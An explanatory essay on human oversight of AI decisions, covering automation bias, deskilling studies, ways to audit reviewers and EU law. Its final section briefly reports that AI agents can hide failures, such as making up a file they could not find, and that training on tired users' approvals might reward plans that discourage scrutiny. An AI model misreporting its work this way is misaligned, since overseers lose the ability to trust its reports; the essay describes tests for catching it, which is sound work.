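The best-known evidence that a better AI makes people careless comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the respondents' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice.

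| Help | AI alone | Recruiter's accuracy | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 74% |
| Nearly perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the weaker AI and about 19 with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters grew complacent with the stronger AI and followed it, and that firms may get better results from a worse AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* repeats this interpretation and calls the results "clear and striking".

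The one-point difference in accuracy between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance. It approaches statistical significance only on a ten-point score that also rewards confidence in right answers, where it is about 0.2 points. Recruiters with the stronger AI also spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it hadn't made them hurry. The strongest finding is that the weaker AI made recruiters take 50% longer.

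The popular account leaves out that the stronger AI would have scored 85% without the recruiters, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*. The recruiters lowered its score by about 11 points. He argues that they relied on the AI too little, and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described the stronger AI as having made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so the wording might explain part of the difference in behaviour.

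Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate went against it on about 26 of every 100 applications. Their average final accuracy implies that about 8 of those overrides were useful and 18 harmful, so they corrected about half of the AI's errors but also rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe, so these splits are only approximate. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI still overrode it 15% of the time, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was almost never wrong, and nearly all of those overrides must have been harmful.

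So this experiment, like the four clinical failures, mainly shows harmful overriding. Experience didn't protect against it, as the nearly perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 points for less experienced recruiters and about 11 for more experienced ones. Dell'Acqua suggests that the experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped with the weaker AI and hurt with the nearly perfect one.

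The experiment lasted about an hour per person, and recruiters got no feedback on the applications that counted. It doesn't show what they would have done after a year of finding out that their overrides were usually wrong.

### Novices, and experts outside their field

The *theory of technology dominance* predicts who is most likely to give up control. In the 1980s, large professional firms built expert systems to spread scarce knowledge among their staff, but about a decade later they had all but abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory in 1998 to explain why. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the original propositions and adds to them.

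According to the theory, among people with little or moderate experience, those with less experience rely on a system more. Experienced people rely on it mainly when the task is complex, they know the system and it fits the way they think. The theory predicts that reliance improves decisions when the user is about as expert as the system, but that when the system is more expert, the risk of a poor decision is greater for users who know less. The theory also predicts that, over the longer term, users lose skill and their profession stops developing.

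When the expertise gap is wide, the people who rely on a system most are the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers’ judgments*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004) tested decision aids on users with different levels of expertise and warned that novices may decide worse when the aid's expertise exceeds their own.

That warning is a poor forecast of accuracy with recent AI. The junior radiographers in Taiwan had the widest gap and gained the most. The theory assumes that the user and the computer, an "electronic colleague", work through a decision together, so a novice who misunderstands the process could spoil the result. When an AI supplies a complete answer, the novice can do much less damage. The theory is better at describing who controls the decision, because a novice who gets better results by copying the AI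 has no influence on them.

In their extension, Sutton and colleagues suggest that novices don't notice this partly because they put their effort into operating the system instead of thinking about the decision. Novices may also overestimate what they know because the system's knowledge feels like their own. The paper is theoretical, so these explanations still need testing with current AI.

The expertise gap also varies from question to question, even for one person. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes *professional domain drift*, in which a professional uses a language model for work in a neighbouring field that they can't properly assess, such as a tax lawyer asking for an economic forecast. The question looks familiar and the lawyer has the authority to sign the result, so nothing prompts them to get help. Remedies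 that ask people to slow down and reflect depend on people knowing when they lack the expertise to judge an answer.

Yang and Ma propose giving the model a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak fields, so that it adds more warnings where the user is weak. In a pilot, when the profile listed computing as a strength, warnings appeared on 3% of computing questions and on all medical and legal ones. When the profile was a literature specialist's, warnings appeared on all computing questions. The pilot had no human users, so it shows that models can follow such a profile, but not that doing so helps users judge the answers more accurately.

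### When deferring is simply right

Deferring to a more accurate AI is in many cases good judgement rather than a failure. Patients defer to surgeons, and few people recheck a calculator. Someone whose overrides do more harm than good should stop overriding, and the recruiters and clinicians in the four failed studies would have been right more often if they had done so.

Deferring to the AI is right when four things are true. The AI has proved more accurate than the person on cases like the present one, not just on average. The person has no important information that the AI lacks. The AI's errors are of a kind the person would accept, since an AI that makes fewer errors overall can still miss more cancers. Finally, the AI has been tested under similar conditions. A reviewer who can't assess individual answers may still be able to check most of these.

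The objection justifies letting the AI decide, but not calling the result a human decision. A *nominal review*, in which a person formally approves each case but can't improve the outcome, creates problems of its own.

The most practical problem is false security. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans with 99% accuracy, and the hospital assumes its reviewers will catch half of the errors. If the reviewers accept every AI reading, 100 errors remain instead of the 50 the hospital expected. The hospital may also have chosen a cheaper AI, or skipped other tests, because it was counting on the reviewers. At one minute per scan, it has paid for about 167 hours of review that caught no errors.

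Rubber-stamping also removes a warning that the AI has become less accurate. If a person who is right 70% of the time answers independently, they will disagree with a 99% accurate AI on about 304 of every 1,000 cases. If a new scanner then cuts the AI's accuracy to 80%, disagreements rise to about 380, too large an increase to put down to chance. Before the change, the person was right to defer on nearly every case. After it, they still couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, but comparing their recorded answers with the AI's would show that something had changed. If they just approve the AI's answers, the rate of disagreement is zero both before and after.

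The expertise gap also hurts people who contest a decision. A patient who asks the doctor to look again, or an applicant who appeals to a loan officer, expects a second judgement. If the reviewer can only repeat the AI's answer, the appeal goes back to the system that made the mistake. The reviewer is still responsible for errors they had no realistic way to catch. Whoever set the AI's threshold, perhaps an engineer at the vendor, has decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed illness, although the hospital believes its doctors make that choice.

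An organisation that openly lets the AI decide keeps the AI's accuracy and at least knows that nobody is checking individual cases. It can then move reviewers to work where they make a difference, such as testing the AI on new equipment or hearing appeals with enough time and expertise to reach a different answer.

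## How working with AI changes the person's skill

The expertise gap widens when the AI improves or the person's skill declines. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation causes this decline in industrial plant operators and pilots. An automatic system takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle its failures. But operators keep up their skill by doing routine work, so the *irony of automation* is that the more reliable the system is, the less practice they have had when it fails.

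Bainbridge also pointed out that an automated plant can rely for years on skills that its operators acquired before automation. The operators of her day had learned by controlling plants by hand, a chance their successors would not get. Experienced workers can therefore lose a skill, and newcomers can fail to acquire it. Researchers can detect a loss by comparing workers with their own earlier performance. Newcomers have no such record, so researchers need to compare them with a group that learned without the machine.

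Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. These agents carry out many steps by themselves while a person approves or stops them. This is a position paper, and there is less direct evidence for its claim than the title suggests.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible adenomas on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software was active only on some dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software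 arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

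Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The largest fall, 12 points, came at the centre with the highest earlier detection rate, as we would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

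A loss of unaided skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results with the software switched on. With its help the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain here would have brought the rate to about 34%. So either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become worse even with help.

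If the fall is real, some of the trials in which AI raised detection may also have overstated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the unaided groups may have been performing below their usual standard.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that some of the change could be *skill reallocation*. When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning the picture and more exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what the software has found. They regard this as harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

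Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the hypothesis in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

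| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than before. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm.

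Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They followed a single hospital for three years after it put the software in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could have hidden a small loss in this study too.

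Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen may look less actively on days without it, but may recover after they stop using it entirely. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, though it would be just as bad for patients examined on those days.

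### Students and programmers who don't learn

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand high school students practise mathematics and then take an exam without any help. During practice, some students had only their notes and textbook, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version that teachers had helped design, with instructions meant to protect learning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

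| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students often asked the ordinary chatbot for the solution and copied it, and did not notice that they were learning less. The tutor version prevented most of the harm. Its students more than doubled their practice grades, but did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook. In both cases, a teacher or employer who judged learning by the quality of the assisted work would have greatly overestimated it.

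Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

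The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). They were not reliably faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to do it.

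Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
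| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are small, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, learning may not have to be slow. In the table, the seven who asked only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

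The assistant in that experiment was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents that edit code directly, because their users have even less to think about. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The study compared an agent that wrote the code with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so that its users had to write the code themselves.

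The agent's users produced more accurate pages in less time, but they understood their own code much less well. Beginners submitted work as accurate as that of stronger programmers, and only their answers to questions about the code showed the difference in skill. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started from better pages. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent's users did worse.

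All three experiments measured learning almost immediately, so they don't show whether the gaps lasted. None of them tested whether people who had learned less were worse at catching an AI's mistakes, although a programmer who can't find errors in code would presumably struggle to do so.

### Learning from an AI that is better than you

Working with a superior AI can also improve a person's own skill. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

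The quality of the professionals' moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves had been. The study has no comparison group of players without access to the programs, and some of the improvement could come from memorised openings. Still, the timing strongly suggests that the programs contributed.

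In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people strategic concepts that the chess program AlphaZero used but human players didn't. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts, and discarded those that already showed up in human games. They also discarded any that another neural network couldn't learn from examples, reasoning that people probably couldn't either. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four improved when they tried new positions of the same kinds.

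A study of four grandmasters without a control group is weak evidence, because anyone might improve after a few practice positions. Grandmasters are also among the people best equipped to work out why a surprising move is good. A novice shown the same solutions might have learned nothing, and some of the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero may not be teachable to anyone.

Students can also learn from AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints learned more than those given none, and there was no reliable difference in learning between the two kinds of hint.

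The experiments that found harm and those that found benefit used much the same technology, so the difference seems to lie in who did the work. Professional Go players may not consult a program during a tournament game, so they choose every move themselves and study the program's analysis later, knowing they must play the next game alone. The grandmasters also committed to a move before they saw AlphaZero's. A student who copies a solution has no attempt of their own to compare it with, and neither does a programmer who only accepts an agent's edits.

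Go players also have a strong reason to remember what they learn, since their income depends on playing well without AI. Most people who use AI at work are paid for the finished product, and a better AI gives them less reason to make an effort, as the economic models of authority predict.

### When a lost skill matters

Whether a loss of skill matters depends on what the person is there to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims of human oversight: taking over when the AI fails (*handover*), detecting its errors, and achieving complementarity (which the paper calls *synergy*).

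For handover, the cost depends on how often the person has to work alone. Suppose that a doctor is right 80% of the time before AI arrives and 90% of the time with it, but that the doctor's unaided accuracy then slips to 70%. If the AI is available for a share $s$ of cases, average accuracy is

$$0.9\,s + 0.7\,(1-s)$$

Average accuracy is above the original 80% whenever the AI is available more than half the time. If the AI is available for 99% of cases, the doctor's lost skill lowers average accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. This calculation overstates the AI's benefit if the remaining 1% are the most dangerous cases, as they might be when a new disease appears or a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers.

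How a drop in the person's accuracy affects error detection and complementarity depends on how the pair reaches its decisions. Suppose the person's accuracy falls from 70% to 60% in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where the AI is 80% accurate and the two make errors independently.

| Arrangement | Person at 70% | Person at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves everything | 80% | 80% |
| A router sends the person 200 cases, half of them AI errors | 84% | 82% |
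| The person decides, keeping 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones when the AI disagrees | 81% | 78% |
| The AI and a person answer separately, and a second person breaks ties | 83% | 74% |

The loss of skill doesn't reduce accuracy in the first row, because the person was contributing nothing. It reduces accuracy most in the last row, where two people's unaided answers count directly and both have become worse. So the arrangements that can beat the AI are also the ones that can lose the most accuracy when human skill declines. A hospital that chose one of them based on an old measurement could become less accurate than the AI alone without noticing.

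A weaker person's independent answers also give less warning that the AI has got worse. If the AI's accuracy drops from 99% to 80%, it disagrees with a person who is right 70% of the time in about 76 more cases per 1,000. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the increase is only about 38, which could easily be chance, and for someone who guesses there is no increase.

Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers who supervise AI need to read code, find errors and understand concepts, but that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less. In medicine, the skills most worth keeping are those that help where the AI is weak. A doctor who becomes slower at spotting polyps that the software always finds has lost little, at least while the software is working. The Polish study's main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that are particularly difficult to see, so it doesn't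 show how doctors' skill changed in these harder cases. Budzyń and colleagues agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions.

The loss of skill may also fall on a later generation. A hospital's results can look fine for decades while it relies on doctors who trained before AI. But if their successors never learn to read a scan unaided, eventually nobody will be able to take over from the AI, settle a disputed case or supply the right answers for testing the next AI.

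### Remedies

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who didn't. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection still fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, switching the AI off about half of the time did not prevent it. Okumura and colleagues studied a hospital with a similar division and found no decline.

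Practicing without the AI on live patients also denies those patients whatever benefit it brings. Old cases with known outcomes avoid this problem and let doctors find out at once whether they were right. Such quick feedback is rare in ordinary work, where a radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear of it for years, if ever. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate with practice, but no experiment described here has tested whether feedback protects against skill loss.

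Answering before seeing the AI's advice should help people keep their skill for the same reason it helps Go players, which is that they still have to do the work. Researchers have tested it as a way to reduce over-reliance during the task, but they have not shown that people who answer first for a year keep more of their skill than people who don't. It also gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

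Of the measures to protect people's skills, teaching tools have the best evidence. In a large randomised experiment, the tutor version of the chatbot removed most of the harm to students, though it did not make them better than students without AI. The other measures are still proposals. Balepur and colleagues suggest that coding agents could turn down lazy requests, write simpler code, and leave some parts for the user to write. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating staff between roles and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

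People may not choose such tools for themselves. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding their code less well. In Bastani and colleagues' study, students did not realise that the ordinary chatbot had harmed their learning. An employer who wants staff to stay capable of checking an AI will probably have to pay for the extra time and test their unaided skill instead of asking them about it.

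## Checking that the person still decides, and what to do if not

Reviewers who have kept their skills may still approve whatever the AI recommends. To find out whether reviewers are improving decisions, an organisation has to record what they do while the system is in use.

### What to record

For each case, the log needs:

- the person's first answer, entered before they see the AI's
- the AI's answer, its confidence and the version of the model
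- the final decision
- the time the person spent
- the true outcome, once somebody knows it

Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is no substitute for checking what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior, not an attitude, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A reviewer who distrusts the AI may still approve its answers at the end of a long shift.

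Three figures follow from the log:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{overrides}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{useful share} = \frac{\text{useful overrides}}{\text{overrides}}$$

$$\text{accuracy where the AI was wrong} = \frac{\text{AI errors that the final decision corrected}}{\text{all AI errors}}$$

On yes-or-no questions, the pair beats the AI alone if the useful share is above one half.

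The outcome is usually the hardest item to get. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell whether a reviewer was right to refuse someone the AI had approved. It could lend to a small random share of these applicants to find out. It could also ask a panel to judge old files without seeing the AI's answer, though the panel may share the reviewer's mistakes.

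### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on 900 of them. Each reviewer overrides it 50 times.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Useful overrides | 40 | 5 |
| Harmful overrides | 10 | 45 |
| Useful share | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Final accuracy | 93% | 86% |

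Reviewer A raises the AI's accuracy by three percentage points, and Reviewer B lowers it by four. B's results are what we would expect from overriding 50 cases at random, since those would include, on average, 5 of the AI's 100 errors and 45 of its 900 right answers.

Investigating the overrides is the quickest way to tell A and B apart. Investigating the cases they approved takes longer. A let through 60 of the AI's errors and B let through 95, so a random sample of 200 approved cases would contain about 13 errors for A and 20 for B, a difference that could easily be chance. But an organisation that investigates only the overrides will never count the errors its reviewers missed, so it needs to investigate some approved cases too.

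A low override rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is still deciding. Ten overrides in 1,000 cases could mean that the AI made ten errors and the reviewer caught them all, or that it made 100 and the reviewer approved nearly everything. A falling rate, like the one Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found among radiologists, is ambiguous for the same reason.

The override rate also makes a bad target. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Reviewers who have to reach a 5% override rate can do so by overriding at random.

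### Telling good judgement from inattention

One direct check is to plant errors. The organisation replaces the AI's right answer with a wrong one in a few cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors *canaries*, and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.

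If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, 20 are enough to tell the two reviewers apart. A would catch about eight and B about one. An organisation that set the pass mark at four would misjudge each of them less than 2% of the time.

But realistic planted errors are hard to make. Crude ones test only whether the reviewer is paying attention at all. The AI's past mistakes are better material, but they don't include those nobody noticed. Frequent planted errors might also make reviewers more watchful than usual. And in live work, the software has to intercept each planted answer before anyone acts on it.

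A *blind second reading* doesn't need invented errors. A second person of similar skill judges a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose that the first reviewer overrides the AI in 1% of cases, while the second reader disagrees with it in 60 cases out of 300. If an investigation finds that the AI was right in 58 of the 60, the first reviewer was sensible to approve nearly everything. If the AI was right in only 35, it made at least 25 errors, and the first reviewer, with about three overrides, let most of them through. (The second reader will have been right by luck in some of the 25, so nobody could have caught them all.)

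Periods without the AI show what the reviewer can do alone. The first answers in the log should show this too, but people may put less effort into a first answer when they know the AI's answer is coming. The organisation should choose at random which cases get no AI, because a before-and-after comparison can give the wrong result if the mix of cases changes, as it may have in the Polish colonoscopy study. Old cases with known outcomes are safer to use where working without the AI could harm someone.

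Timing gives weaker evidence but takes little effort to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the cases get harder. Quick approval of an easy case isn't a concern. They also suggest tracking how the override rate changes as people tire, though it could rise or fall. In one study they cite, clinicians accepted fewer automatic alerts from a clinical computer system as they received more of them. A tired reviewer may therefore dismiss everything instead of approving it.

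Someone other than the reviewer has to check these figures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time oversight*, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from *systemic oversight*, in which someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. The log is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may work around it if they expect their employer to use it against them.

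### Who decides, according to European law

European law has its own tests of whether a person or a machine decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to National Law Review, it forbids these decisions unless the person affected consents or another condition applies, such as when a contract requires the decision.

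An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve". According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, regulators expect the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and to know enough to judge the case.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that only the banks made decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

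The Court looked at what happened in practice. A poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that bank staff's involvement made no difference. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

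This comes close to the idea of a de facto decision-maker. But the ruling sets no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. It also concerns credit scores, so how far it applies in areas such as medicine is less certain.

The legal test also doesn't measure whether the reviewer is useful. Reviewer B departs from the AI as often as Reviewer A does, so B could probably show just as much human influence, even though most of B's influence is harmful. A reviewer who examines every case and rightly accepts nearly all of a very good AI's answers might find it harder to show that a person decided. A log of that reviewer's independent first answers would be useful evidence.

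The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 itself. But EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change to how the article works. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. It still has to negotiate the final text.

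The EU's AI Act focuses more on how developers design a system and how organisations staff it. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses.

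These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

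The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Companies therefore still have no official standard for showing that a person can oversee a system effectively.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

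Article 14 assumes that a trained person can notice when the AI is wrong. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), where he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

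Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight is sometimes impossible, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think oversight can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately, trains people for it and spreads it across several roles. Someone who can't tell whether a single credit score is wrong might still notice, over thousands of applications, that the system treats one group unfairly.

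Another reply is that people's ability varies by task. Pairs beat both of their members in three of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies, and ordinary online workers improved on the AI in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. Green's claim is therefore too pessimistic as a general prediction. His proposal still makes sense, because a duty to produce evidence would stop only the arrangements that don't work. But the evidence goes out of date when the model changes or the reviewers lose practice, so an agency would have to keep testing after approval.

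The World Economic Forum article also calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. That would be an improvement only if the test covers judgement as well as access to the override button, because Reviewer B can override the AI and would pass a test of access alone.

### Remedies for people who oversee agents

AI agents make this harder because the person has to follow a long series of actions instead of judging one answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users who face constant requests for permission stop reading them. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents can also hide failures, for example by making up a file they couldn't find.

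They propose six kinds of remedy. Their paper reports no new experiments, and most of the work it draws on is about other kinds of automation.

| Remedy | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Added friction | Users record their own view first, or verify a step before the agent takes it | Experiments with simpler decision aids found less over-reliance, but users disliked it |
| Fewer, better requests | The agent has fixed limits, software makes routine checks, and users review related actions together | Mostly design research and industry practice |
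| Monitoring of the overseer | Review times, override patterns, planted errors | Studies of fatigue support parts of it, but the best warning signs for agents are unknown |
| Training | Regular work without AI, practice at spotting errors and one's own fatigue | Plausible, but no trial has shown that it preserves the ability to oversee agents |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Older automation research supports rotation |
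| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving, and have no output targets | Mostly theory about what effective oversight requires |

Part of the evidence for rotation comes from a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. People who briefly took a task back from the automation were better at noticing its failures afterwards. Better incentives alone may not be enough, since Jain and colleagues' raters kept following the AI's mistakes even when they were paid more for accuracy.

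Mitchell and colleagues say two of the monitoring ideas are their own. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's output gets more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Neither has direct evidence yet.

The second idea addresses a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will reward fluent plans that discourage scrutiny, and users will check even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't show the whole loop happening. A sensible precaution is to discard approvals from reviewers who are missing planted errors.

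Developers can test the agent in a similar way by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted and checking whether it reports that the file is missing. They can also compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits work even when the overseer's judgement is already failing. Reviewing actions in batches reduces interruptions, but it comes too late to stop a payment or a database deletion, so irreversible actions need approval one at a time.

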